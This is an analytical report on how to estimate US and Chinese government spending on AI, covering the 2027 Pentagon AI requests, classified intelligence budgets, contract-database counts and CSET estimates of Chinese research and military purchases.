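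In July the House passed a Pentagon funding bill worth more than $1 trillion, together with a blueprint for a reconciliation bill, according to *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (McDaniel, 2026). The blueprint allowed only $60 billion for defense, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). Even if Congress had put all of that into AI computing and drones, it would have covered about three fifths of the request for those two programs. The House approved the blueprint by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a blueprint before the November elections.

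The White House kept pressing for the full $350 billion, but a week after President Trump's latest appeal, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that any smaller bill would have to address the defense budget shortfall caused by operations in Venezuela and Iran. AI data centers would have faced strong competition for the money in such a bill.

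The Senate Appropriations Committee's November bill would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The drone group would get an additional $3 billion, a small fraction of the $53.6 billion. The summary's leading priorities are munitions, missile defense, fighter aircraft, drones and ships. AI computing isn't among them, although the bill's detailed tables could still contain some money for it.

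Congress had also not finished the annual defense authorization act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in its December 8 version. Even once passed, it would not normally provide the money.

There is no sign that Congress had provided any of the $46.0 billion by early December 2026. Anyone who enters $58.5 billion as AI spending for 2027 is counting mostly money that nobody had approved. If Congress provides nothing for the computing request but funds everything else in the category, the total will be about $12.5 billion.

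Even if a reconciliation bill passed, analysts would find its spending harder to trace than usual. The 2025 reconciliation law funded both broad purposes and specific weapons, but Congress did not publish a statement linking each provision to a line item, as the Congressional Research Service notes it normally does. An analyst could therefore know that Congress had approved a sum for AI without being able to find it in the accounts.

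The Pentagon can also be slow to obligate funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the department for having obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after the law passed. The committee prefers annual funding and has an interest in making the alternative look bad, but the figure is still useful. If AI computing money were obligated at the same rate, obligations after a year would show about half of what Congress had enacted.

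### Civilian agencies

Civilian AI budgets are much smaller and no tidier. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), from a company that tracks government contracts, picks out agencies' mentions of AI in the 2027 request. The amounts it lists are:

| Agency | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | $202 million | AI for rulemaking, permits, public comments and other needs |
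| FBI | $166 million | AI-powered capabilities and better data platforms for responding to terrorism |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $45 million | Detecting biological threats with genomics, laboratory tests and AI |
| Department of Labor | $8 million | AI infrastructure, licenses and training |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | $4.7 million | Infrastructure for testing and expanding AI tools |
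| Office of Personnel Management | $2.5 million | AI for updating federal job classifications |
| Food and Drug Administration | $2 million | Adding AI to two central processing systems |

These requests add up to about $430 million, but that sum is a poor measure of AI spending. The three largest make up 96 percent of it, and, as is common with keyword searches, all three also cover work other than AI. The disease centers' $45 million, for instance, also pays for laboratory diagnostics, and the public summary gives no separate amount for AI. If only a third of the money in those three requests were for AI, the total would fall to about $155 million.

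The list also leaves out a good deal. The National Institutes of Health and the immigration courts both describe plans to use AI but don't give a cost, so the total excludes them. Agencies may not know the full cost themselves. In GovWin's account of a 2026 GAO review, officials who buy AI said that agencies can underestimate its cost by forgetting to include cloud services and computing power.

Research spending is somewhat easier to add up because agencies sort their own projects into NITRD's core AI and crosscut categories. A $20 million climate study that spends $3 million on machine learning would belong in the crosscut, but the total depends on whether the agency reports $20 million or $3 million.

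A federal AI research total is usable only if readers know whether it includes the crosscut and whether it includes defense research. The Pentagon's $874 million for 2022 was part of a science and technology request. Adding it to a civilian total for that year is reasonable if that total is also a request, but adding it to a total that already covers defense would count much of the same research twice.

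## Secret budgets and what can be inferred from them

Published budgets also include money whose purpose the government doesn't explain. The United States discloses totals for its intelligence programs, publishes the names and costs of some secret projects, and lists others under headings such as "classified programs". These figures contain very little direct information about AI, but they rule out some of the larger claims about secret spending on it.

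### Two intelligence totals

The United States pays for intelligence through two programs. The National Intelligence Program covers work that serves national policymakers or several agencies, such as satellite imagery. It funds all of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. It also funds part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program covers intelligence for military operations.

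For fiscal year 2027, the government requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). It requested $50.0 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. Apart from some unclassified appropriations, the government publishes nothing about the contents of either total.

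The law requires disclosure of only the national figure. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* traces this requirement to the 9/11 Commission's recommendation that the intelligence agencies declassify their budget. Since 2007, ODNI has had to disclose the amount Congress appropriated no later than 30 days after the fiscal year ends. A later law required it to disclose the amount requested as well, which first became public in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that no statute requires disclosure of the military figure. The Pentagon publishes it by choice, so a future secretary could stop, leaving researchers with only the national figure.

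| Fiscal year | National program request | Military program request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73.4 billion | $28.2 billion | $101.6 billion |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

All the growth in the 2027 request is in the military program, which would rise by 49 percent. The Department of War's only explanation is that the total matches the secretary's strategic priorities. AI could account for some of the extra $16.4 billion, but so could satellites, drones or the cost of recent operations.

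Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for the military program in 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026), 8 percent less than the request. But in 2024 it gave the national program $4.1 billion more than the agencies had requested.

The two programs also do not contain all secret spending. Both exclude spending on a classified missile unrelated to intelligence, for example, and ODNI says that other departments may do some intelligence-related work for their own needs, which the totals leave out.

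### Named lines with hidden contents

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request publicly lists one line for secret AI, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". The Department of War says the money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that details are available at a higher classification. Deterrence means discouraging an enemy from attacking, so the money could be for cyber weapons, drones, missile warning or many other things.

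The line shows that the Pentagon requested $2.4 billion for classified work that it considers AI, nearly five times the $0.5 billion it requested for its publicly described "pace-setting projects". The Pentagon's total request for classified AI may be higher, because other secret programs may use AI without mentioning it in their titles.

Like the money for AI data centers, the $2.4 billion was a mandatory request. The president's request for the annual defense bill contained only $514 million of mandatory money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, so it could not have included the AI line. The committee later moved mandatory money into its own bill, but its public summary doesn't show whether that money included the $2.4 billion. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Congress had funded the line.

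Entries outside AI in the same budget document vary in how much they disclose. For an ordinary program, the Army's Patriot interceptors, the department lists 1,429 missiles for $6.1 billion, so readers can calculate that each costs about $4.3 million. For a newer air-to-air missile, it lists the total cost, $990 million for the Air Force and $676 million for the Navy, but not the number of missiles. A $7.7 billion entry for satellites that track aircraft has a short public description, with the rest withheld. The AI entry discloses less than any of these, because readers can't tell what kind of thing the money would buy.

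### "Classified programs" and pass-through money

Much larger sums have no project name. For 2027, the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, requested $74.3 billion for unspecified classified programs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How '27 Budget Requests Compare*. That is more than half of the two intelligence totals combined.

The $74.3 billion cannot all be assumed to fund secret Air Force projects, because the Air Force budget includes "pass-through" money that goes straight to other agencies and that the Air Force never controls. The magazine puts the usual pass-through share at 21 to 22 percent of the department's budget, which would be $83 billion to $87 billion in 2027. That is more than the total classified amount, so either the share has fallen or some pass-through money isn't in the classified lines. The magazine says it is unclear how much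 of the classified money would stay with the Air Force. An analyst who assigned all of it to the Air Force, and then added an estimate for the agencies that receive the pass-through money, would count some of it twice.

Classified funds occasionally become public knowledge when the government moves them. The Pentagon needs approval from Congress to shift large sums between purposes, a process called reprogramming, and news of the request can get out. Novelly (2026) reports in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* that the House side agreed to a shift of classified Air Force funds as part of a plan to pay for a radar plane. Such reports show that a classified account had money to spare, but usually not what the money was originally for.

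### Subtraction

The most direct way to look for secret spending is to subtract the itemized amounts from a published total, after checking that both are from the same year and budget stage. The remainder is money that the government included in the total but didn't itemize.

The Pentagon's technology category for 2027 is a good test because the answer is public. Suppose the department had left out the row for AI-enabled deterrence. The analyst would subtract the drone program, the AI computing and the pace-setting projects from the category's total:

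$102.5 billion − $53.6 billion − $46.0 billion − $0.5 billion = $2.4 billion

This gives the right amount, but only the title, which the department chose to print, shows that the money is for AI.

Most remainders are harder to interpret. They can include rounding, small unlisted items, or a public program that the analyst put in the wrong category. In a budget of more than $1 trillion, these can easily add up to billions of dollars, so a remainder of that size isn't by itself evidence of a secret program.

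Subtracting a program's published parts from its total can also leave nothing even when some information about the program is classified. The drone program's five published parts add up to exactly $53.6 billion, although the department says more information about the program is available at a higher classification. In that case, some of what the money would be used for is secret, but the amount is public.

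### Following classified lines over time

Another method is to follow the same classified budget line from year to year. A sudden increase may mean that a secret program has started or moved into production. Before drawing that conclusion, analysts need to find out how much of the increase reflects growth in the whole budget.

The Air Force department's classified amount rose from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $74.3 billion in the 2027 request, or 36 percent. The department's entire budget would rise by 30 percent, so the classified share would grow only from 17.8 percent to 18.7 percent. Had the share stayed at 17.8 percent, the classified amount would still have reached $70.8 billion. Growth in the total budget therefore accounts for all but about $3.6 billion of the $19.8 billion increase.

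Even the $3.6 billion may not fund new work. If the Air Force unveils a secret aircraft and moves its $5 billion budget to a public line, classified spending falls by $5 billion even though the Air Force has cut nothing. Likewise, classified spending rises when a public program becomes secret. An analyst can catch some of these moves by checking whether a public line of about the same size appeared or disappeared in the same year.

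Neither method can separate AI spending from other spending in a classified budget line. A line that pays for satellites, aircraft and software has a single total, and growth in that total could come from any of the three.

### The 2013 leak

Leaks are the only public source that has shown the inside of an intelligence topline. In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of that year's secret budget request for the National Intelligence Program, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The total was $52.6 billion. This wasn't a revelation, since the government had already disclosed the requested total. What was new was how the agencies divided it:

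| Agency | 2013 request |
|---|---|
| CIA | $14.7 billion |
| NSA | $10.8 billion |
| National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites | $10.3 billion |
| All others | $16.8 billion |

People who followed intelligence budgets closely greatly underestimated the CIA's budget, even though the CIA is a single agency that everyone knew about. Secret AI spending is even harder to estimate from a topline because it's spread across agencies and mixed with other work.

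The leak provides almost no information about AI today. The newspaper withheld much of the document after consulting officials, and the parts it published gave no total for AI. They also covered only the national program, leaving out a military request of $19.2 billion. The document showed what the agencies had requested, and Congress appropriated about that amount, $52.7 billion, but automatic budget cuts then reduced this to $49.0 billion.

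The bigger problem with the 2013 budget request is its age. The agencies wrote it about a decade before ChatGPT, when they had no reason to buy tens of thousands of AI chips. A researcher could still apply the 2013 proportions to the 2027 total, which would give the CIA 28 percent, or about $23 billion. But that assumes the agencies' shares have hardly changed in 14 years, and the researcher would still have to guess how much of the CIA's money goes to AI.

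### The $9 billion for chips

A more recent leak concerns AI directly. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to supply the spy agencies with advanced chips, according to a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was also reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

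The story relies on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but didn't give a different figure. The amounts are plausible compared with the Pentagon's $46.0 billion computing request, but the comparison doesn't confirm them.

It isn't clear which budget the $9 billion belongs to. The national program's request was the same in 2027 as in 2026, so a new $9 billion item inside it would have required equal cuts elsewhere. The military program grew by $16.4 billion, so it could more easily have included the item. The money could also be part of the Pentagon's own computing request, which the Department of War describes as a move toward "Joint and Interagency AI investment", or it could be separate from all three. A researcher who added the $9 billion to the $46.0 billion might therefore be counting the same chips twice.

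The story is also some evidence that the spy agencies don't have a huge hidden AI effort. Officials said the agencies hadn't set aside enough money in past years for facilities that could run current chips. As a result, the CIA, the NSA and others couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Officials who want $9 billion have a reason to describe a shortage, and an agency could have other systems that the officials didn't mention. Still, if the agencies were secretly far ahead in AI computing, they would probably have the chips to run a commercial chatbot.

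### How much of the toplines could be for AI?

When a budget has no breakdown, a researcher can assume an AI intensity coefficient, the estimated fraction of a wider spending category that goes to AI, and calculate the AI spending it implies.

AI spending = assumed share × topline

| Assumed AI share | National program ($81.9 billion) | Military program ($50.0 billion) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
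| 5 percent | $4.1 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 10 percent | $8.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $13.2 billion |

The shares are assumptions, and no agency has published a real one. The only firm limit on AI spending is the combined topline of the two requests, $131.9 billion. The true figure must be far lower, because the requests also cover satellites, buildings and the whole of the CIA. If the intelligence agencies spent $100 billion a year on AI, they would have only $31.9 billion left for everything else.

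The reported $9 billion chip request narrows the range a little if the toplines include it. It alone would be 6.8 percent of the combined total, so 1 percent would be much too low and 5 percent slightly low. If the $9 billion is elsewhere in the budget, even 1 percent remains possible. The $800 million is about 0.7 percent of the 2026 requests. If that money came from the intelligence programs, AI probably made up at least 1 percent of their spending that year, because the agencies must also have paid for software, data and staff.

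This method cannot measure growth in AI spending. If an analyst assumes AI's share is 5 percent in both years, estimated AI spending rises from $5.8 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2027. That 14 percent increase comes entirely from the toplines, and satellites or any other category with a fixed assumed share would show the same growth.

Adding estimates of intelligence AI spending to a figure for defense AI could count the same money twice. The Military Intelligence Program is defense spending by definition, and much of the National Intelligence Program's money is also in defense accounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its defense bill as funding both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. *FY2026 Department of War Apportionment* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), gives the military departments instructions about National Intelligence Program money,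 which they would not need if the money were held elsewhere.

Project Maven shows how the overlap can arise. According to Toh and Ayoub, an intelligence agency for maps and imagery took over Maven's work on that kind of data in 2023, while the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the related Maven Smart System through 2029. Maven's funding is therefore probably split between the intelligence toplines and public defense lines. Adding the $6.6 billion from the 5 percent assumption to a total that already covers the defense budget would count any shared money twice.

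### What the government may know

Congress has better information than the public. The intelligence agencies send the House and Senate intelligence committees classified books that explain each program's budget. The Senate committee then writes a secret schedule of the amounts it would authorize. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that this schedule has "the legal status of public law". The committee's rules allow any senator to read it, but the public can't.

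Even someone with a security clearance might not find a total for AI spending, because the classified budgets may lack a separate line for it, as the Pentagon's unclassified budget did. Toh and Ayoub say that defense organizations with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, but this doesn't mean that anyone has totaled it.

Public statements from Congress in 2026 show more interest in AI but give no amounts. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that its 2027 bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reports that the bill would significantly increase funding for access to the most advanced AI models, which could mean $50 million or $5 billion. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a chief AI officer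 for the intelligence agencies. An officer with authority over all of them would be well placed to compile a total for their AI spending.

The Senate's bill would require secret reports that come closer to an inventory. One would describe how the intelligence agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes. Others would cover any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. If these provisions become law, the committees will learn about new uses earlier than they do now. But a list of novel uses would miss routine ones, and the committee's public summary doesn't mention costs.

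Some measurements of AI capability are becoming secret too. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) writes that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the NSA and two other parts of the government to develop a classified process for testing how good advanced AI models are at cyber operations. His letter concerns reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, had been told to stop publishing its results. If those reports are right, outsiders will lose some information about models that companies sell openly, as well as about the government's own systems.

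The Senate's intelligence bill could make secret budgets harder to study. It would require the government to use secure systems for the National Intelligence Program's budget work, including committing and spending the money. This would protect information that foreign spies could use, but it might also remove some of the clues in ordinary financial records that researchers now rely on.

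## Contract records in the United States and China

Government budgets list planned purchases, while contracts show what a government has agreed to buy, from which company and often for how much. Contracts are especially useful for studying China, whose published budgets contain much less detail than American ones.

### Searching contracts for AI

Researchers usually search a database for contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or similar terms, then add up the results. As with budget documents, this misses AI work that the descriptions don't mention and includes contracts that mention AI only in passing.

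GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes cases in which vendors introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. The contract in such a case might describe only ordinary software. The 13 AI purchases that GAO examined in depth involved 44 contracts and other agreements, so even a search that found every relevant record would not give the number of AI systems.

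A search can also match a company's name. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* searched five years of federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In the industry category with nearly all the money, only AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences had more than five contracts. Some of these contracts may have been for AI, but the search probably found others because of the companies' names.

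An analyst can correct for both errors by reading a sample of the contracts. Suppose a database holds 100,000 contracts and a search finds 500. The analyst reads 100 of the 500 and judges that 80 are for AI, which suggests that about 400 of the 500 are. The analyst also reads 1,000 of the 99,500 contracts that the search rejected and finds two that are for AI, which suggests that the search missed about 199.

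500 found − 100 false + 199 missed = 599

The estimate of missed contracts is shaky because it is based on only two that the analyst found. If the analyst had found one, the total would be about 500, and if the analyst had found four, it would be about 798. Reading more of the rejected contracts would narrow the range.

A search can find too few contracts and still overstate their total value. Suppose the 400 contracts it correctly identifies are worth $2 million each, the 100 it wrongly includes are large computer support deals worth $10 million each, and the 199 it misses are worth $1 million each. The search would give a total of $1.8 billion, when the true total is about $1.0 billion.

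### The Brookings series

The best-known count of US government AI contracts is a series from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Its researchers search contract descriptions in a database run by the company Leadership Connect. The latest installment, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), compares three batches of contracts, labeled in the table by report year.

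| Batch | Contracts | Obligated | Ceilings | Obligations as a share of ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74 percent |
| 2024 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15 percent |
| 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8 percent |

Between the 2022 and 2026 batches, contract ceilings grew about 259-fold, obligations about 28-fold, and the number of contracts less than fourfold. The government had committed less than a twelfth of the $91.8 billion ceiling.

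The Defense Department's dominance also depends partly on whether it is measured by contract ceilings or by obligations. The department has 98.9 percent of the ceilings in the 2026 batch, and Denford and colleagues conclude that all other agencies have become "a rounding error". In the 2024 batch, it had 95 percent of the ceilings, but TIME reported that it accounted for $557 million of the $675 million obligated, or 83 percent. Civilian agencies therefore had 17 percent of the obligations and only 5 percent of the ceilings. The department would probably still be far ahead on obligations in 2026, but perhaps by a smaller margin than on ceilings.

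Most of the jump in ceilings in 2024 came from contracts under which agencies had not yet obligated any money. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, report 226 such new contracts with ceilings of $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million. Their ceilings add up to $4.14 billion, about nine tenths of the total. Larson and colleagues interpret these contracts as a shift from experimenting with AI to putting it into use, which seems premature because nobody had ordered anything under them.

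Without those 251 contracts, the ceilings add up to about $420 million, yet agencies had obligated $675 million. A contract's obligations shouldn't exceed its ceiling, so some ceilings are probably missing or wrong.

Totals can be too high when several companies share one contract ceiling. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon for a cloud computing arrangement worth up to $9 billion. A database that listed the full $9 billion under each company would add up to $36 billion. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department has awarded about $1 billion of work under the arrangement so far. The many identical $15 million ceilings in the 2024 batch could also reflect a shared ceiling, although the Brookings researchers suggest that $15 million was the most the officials could sign for.

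### How fast did the contracts grow?

The 2026 article says that obligations rose 966 percent from the previous batch. That percentage is correct for an increase from $675 million to $7.2 billion, but it isn't an annual growth rate, and the two totals may not be comparable.

The 2024 report is partly cumulative. It lists 657 Defense Department contracts, more than the 489 in the whole batch, so the figure must include the 254 defense contracts from the earlier batch. That leaves 403 new ones. The 2026 figure of 1,319 covers only new contracts, since Dawson, Denford and Desouza describe them in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* as part of the 1,743 new contracts. The article presents 254, 657 and 1,319 as a single series, in which defense contracts double at the last step. The number of new defense contracts more than tripled, from 403 to 1,319.

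It is less clear whether the 2024 dollar totals are also cumulative. The report puts $4.13 billion of new ceilings in two industry categories. That is 98 percent of the new ceilings if the $4.56 billion total includes the earlier $355 million, and 90 percent if it doesn't. The 2026 article says that the two categories account for 98 percent of spending, which fits the cumulative reading, although that figure may describe the later batch. If the totals are cumulative, new obligations in the 2024 batch were $414 million, not $675 million.

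The reports also disagree about dates. Larson and colleagues say that their new contracts cover the year to August 2023. The 2026 article says that the same batch runs from January 2022 to September 2023, about 20 months. The 2026 batch covers two and a half years, so its $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year. How much faster that is depends on how one reads the 2024 report:

| Reading of the 2024 total | Period | Obligations per year | Increase by the 2026 batch |
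|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts only, $675 million | 12 months | $675 million | 4.3-fold |
| New contracts only, $675 million | 20 months | $405 million | 7.1-fold |
| Cumulative, leaving $414 million | 12 months | $414 million | 7.0-fold |
| Cumulative, leaving $414 million | 20 months | $248 million | 11.6-fold |

If the $7.2 billion also includes the earlier batches, each of these increases is about a tenth smaller. Growth is rapid in every version, but researchers can't tell from the published reports whether it was fourfold or twelvefold.

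The batches also differ in age. Agencies add money to a contract over several years, and many contracts in the 2026 batch were already one or two years old when the researchers added them up. Most contracts in the 2024 batch were younger when they were counted, and some of the 251 empty ones may have received money since. A fairer test would compare obligations over the same period of each contract, such as its first 12 months.

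Some percentages in the 2026 article don't match its own dollar amounts. It says the Defense Department's ceilings rose 1,605 percent, but an increase from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000 percent. It gives the health department's increase from $27 million to $138 million as 448 percent, but the correct figure is 411 percent. The 2022 figures also differ between reports. The original report found 663 contracts, of which only 504 had a dollar value, and more than $1 billion in one industry category. The later reports give 472 contracts and $261 million in obligations for that batch without explaining the revision. Starting from $1 billion would reduce the 28-fold rise in obligations to about sevenfold.

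### Other counts of the same government

Two other counts show much slower growth up to 2024. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion for those three fiscal years and finds that they grew only 6 percent over the period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds about $1.9 billion in contracts from 2022 to 2024, with the yearly total rising from roughly $580 million to $690 million.

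These totals differ almost threefold for nearly the same period, presumably because they are based on different definitions of an AI contract, but neither shows explosive growth by the end of 2024. If the surge in the Brookings data is real, most of it should have come in 2025 and early 2026. That is plausible, since the Pentagon signed several large AI agreements in 2025, but agencies may also have become more likely to mention AI in their contract descriptions.

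Stanford HAI counts money only from the point when AI first appears in a contract's records. If an agency adds an AI task in the eighth year of a ten-year computer services contract, the count leaves out the money from the first seven years. A researcher who found the same contract with a keyword search and used its lifetime total would include that money.

The U.S. government also funds AI through grants and other agreements. By Stanford's count, it put $15.9 billion into AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, four times the $3.9 billion it put into contracts. Another $650 million went through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the usual purchasing rules and are often used by the Pentagon for prototypes. A study limited to ordinary contracts would miss most of this money, although many of the grants probably support research in which AI is only a tool.

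### Counting by company

Toh and Ayoub choose companies that specialize in military AI and add up their defense contracts, which avoids relying on keywords. In fiscal year 2025, Palantir had $903 million in defense revenue and the drone maker Anduril had $912 million. Toh and Ayoub call these amounts revenue, but US procurement data usually record obligations, so payments may differ.

This method finds Palantir contracts that never mention AI. It also counts everything the chosen companies sell, including the airframes of Anduril's drones, and leaves out AI sold by other companies. Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, had $76 billion in contract revenue that year. If 3 percent of that were for AI, it would be $2.3 billion, more than Palantir and Anduril received together.

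Resellers create another gap. The U.S. military has used Anthropic's AI models through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so contract records may list some of the spending on those models under Palantir or Amazon. Adding Anthropic's sales to Palantir's contracts could then count the same dollars twice.

The study's growth rates also need careful interpretation. It reports a median yearly increase of 143 percent in Anduril's defense revenue. The rise from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025 is a compound growth rate of about 80 percent a year. Both rates are very high, but only the compound rate, applied every year, gives the 2025 revenue from the 2019 figure.

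A count by company shows better than a keyword search whether specialized AI firms are winning more defense business. It can't give a total for military AI, and the study doesn't use it for that.

### China's public research budget

China's finance ministry publishes broad totals for science spending but does not list AI separately. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has made the most detailed public estimates of the AI portion. The first, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), estimated an AI share for each kind of research and multiplied it by the ministry's total for 2018.

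| Kind of research | Total | Assumed AI share | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3 percent | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10 percent | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10 percent | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

The estimate of AI's share of basic research funding is the most reliable. A keyword search of grants from China's main science foundation found 1,268 related to AI, which made up 3.1 percent of grant funding. Under the foundation's own categories, AI alone received 1.2 percent, and AI and automation together received 3.2 percent.

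For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read descriptions of 594 projects for which the government was seeking proposals. Only 22 met a strict standard that required explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method such as neural networks. A total of 85 met a looser standard that also accepted robots and "smart" systems. These projects made up about 3 and 13 percent of funding, respectively, assuming that projects in the same program received equal amounts. The researchers lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because much of that money would probably go to hardware. With 13 percent, the top of the overall range would have been about $10 billion.

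The military estimate is closer to guesswork. The ministry left $44.8 billion of science spending unexplained, and the researchers treated all of it as military, although they called this highly unlikely. Following an earlier study, they counted 60 percent of it as research, then assumed that AI's share was similar to the civilian share. Both ends of the military range depend on these assumptions, so even the low figure of $0.3 billion isn't a true lower bound.

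The estimate was still useful for rejecting much larger figures. In 2018 a US Air Force general had predicted that China's total spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often repeated the figure as if it were government research spending. Acharya and Arnold concluded that the government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, and almost certainly not tens of billions. Their data are from 2018, so they are weak evidence about spending since ChatGPT's release.

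### Chinese military purchases

The Chinese military and state-owned defense companies have also published purchasing notices online. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 of them from April to November 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret. Researchers can't see the contents of those notices, but they can at least count them, which is rarely possible with secret American contracts.

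The public notices included 18,354 equipment contracts. A search for 14 keywords found 523 of them, and after reading these the researchers removed 180, about a third, as irrelevant. "Learning", for example, had matched military education as well as machine learning. Studies that skip this review may overcount AI contracts. The researchers did not report checking for AI contracts that the search had missed.

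The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public total. Only 205 gave a price, averaging about $240,000, which comes to roughly $49 million. CSET nevertheless reported that the Chinese military probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure comes from applying the 1.9 percent to an estimated equipment budget of $86 billion:

$86 billion × 1.9 percent = $1.6 billion

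The $1.6 billion estimate is a reasonable rough guess but not a lower bound, although the researchers call it a floor because secret projects and much research are missing from the data. The 1.9 percent used to calculate it is a share of contracts, not of money, so if the average AI contract cost half as much as the average equipment purchase, the estimate would fall to $0.8 billion. The estimate could also be too low. Defense companies and research institutes, rather than the armed services, had issued most of the notices. Among the services, about one contract in 20 involved AI, and using 5 percent would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion.

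Fedasiuk and colleagues pair this figure with the $2.7 billion from the 2019 study to suggest a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. The lower figure is for equipment in 2020 and the upper one is for research in 2018. If the two don't overlap, it would make more sense to add them, for a total of up to $4.3 billion. Their general conclusion, that the military was spending a few billion dollars a year, holds either way.

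*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers a larger and more recent sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. If the others had the same average price, the total would be about $730 million over two years.

These researchers counted a contract as AI when a keyword list and a language model both classified it that way, and a person decided when the two disagreed. This saves a great deal of reading, but nobody automatically checks a contract that both methods misclassify. The definition is also broad enough to include data collection and hardware that "may incorporate" AI, so some of the $535.5 million surely paid for other things.

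The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The value of the notices rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The researchers exclude January through April because many notices from those months of 2023 are missing, which would have exaggerated the growth.

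The sample almost certainly omits the biggest projects. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years and found none for a major weapons system. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months. A request and an award can concern the same purchase, so adding the requests to the 2,857 awards would count some purchases twice.

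In the Brookings data, Pentagon contracts total $90.7 billion, 169 times China's $535.5 million. But the Pentagon figure adds up the contracts' maximum values, and the Chinese figure leaves out secret contracts and those without prices.

### Announced funds and invested money

China's government also invests in companies through guidance funds, which combine public money with money from private investors and state-owned companies. The funds' announced sizes are very large. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, warned that it was unclear how much of China's announced AI money was being spent, and who was providing and receiving it.

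Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate actual spending from the announcements. They identified 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology and had announced targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so the 48 funds would have raised at most $209 billion. One well-documented fund for computer chips was investing about 20 percent of its capital a year, an unusually fast pace. At that rate, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. The researchers generously estimated that $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI, or about 1 percent of the announced amount.

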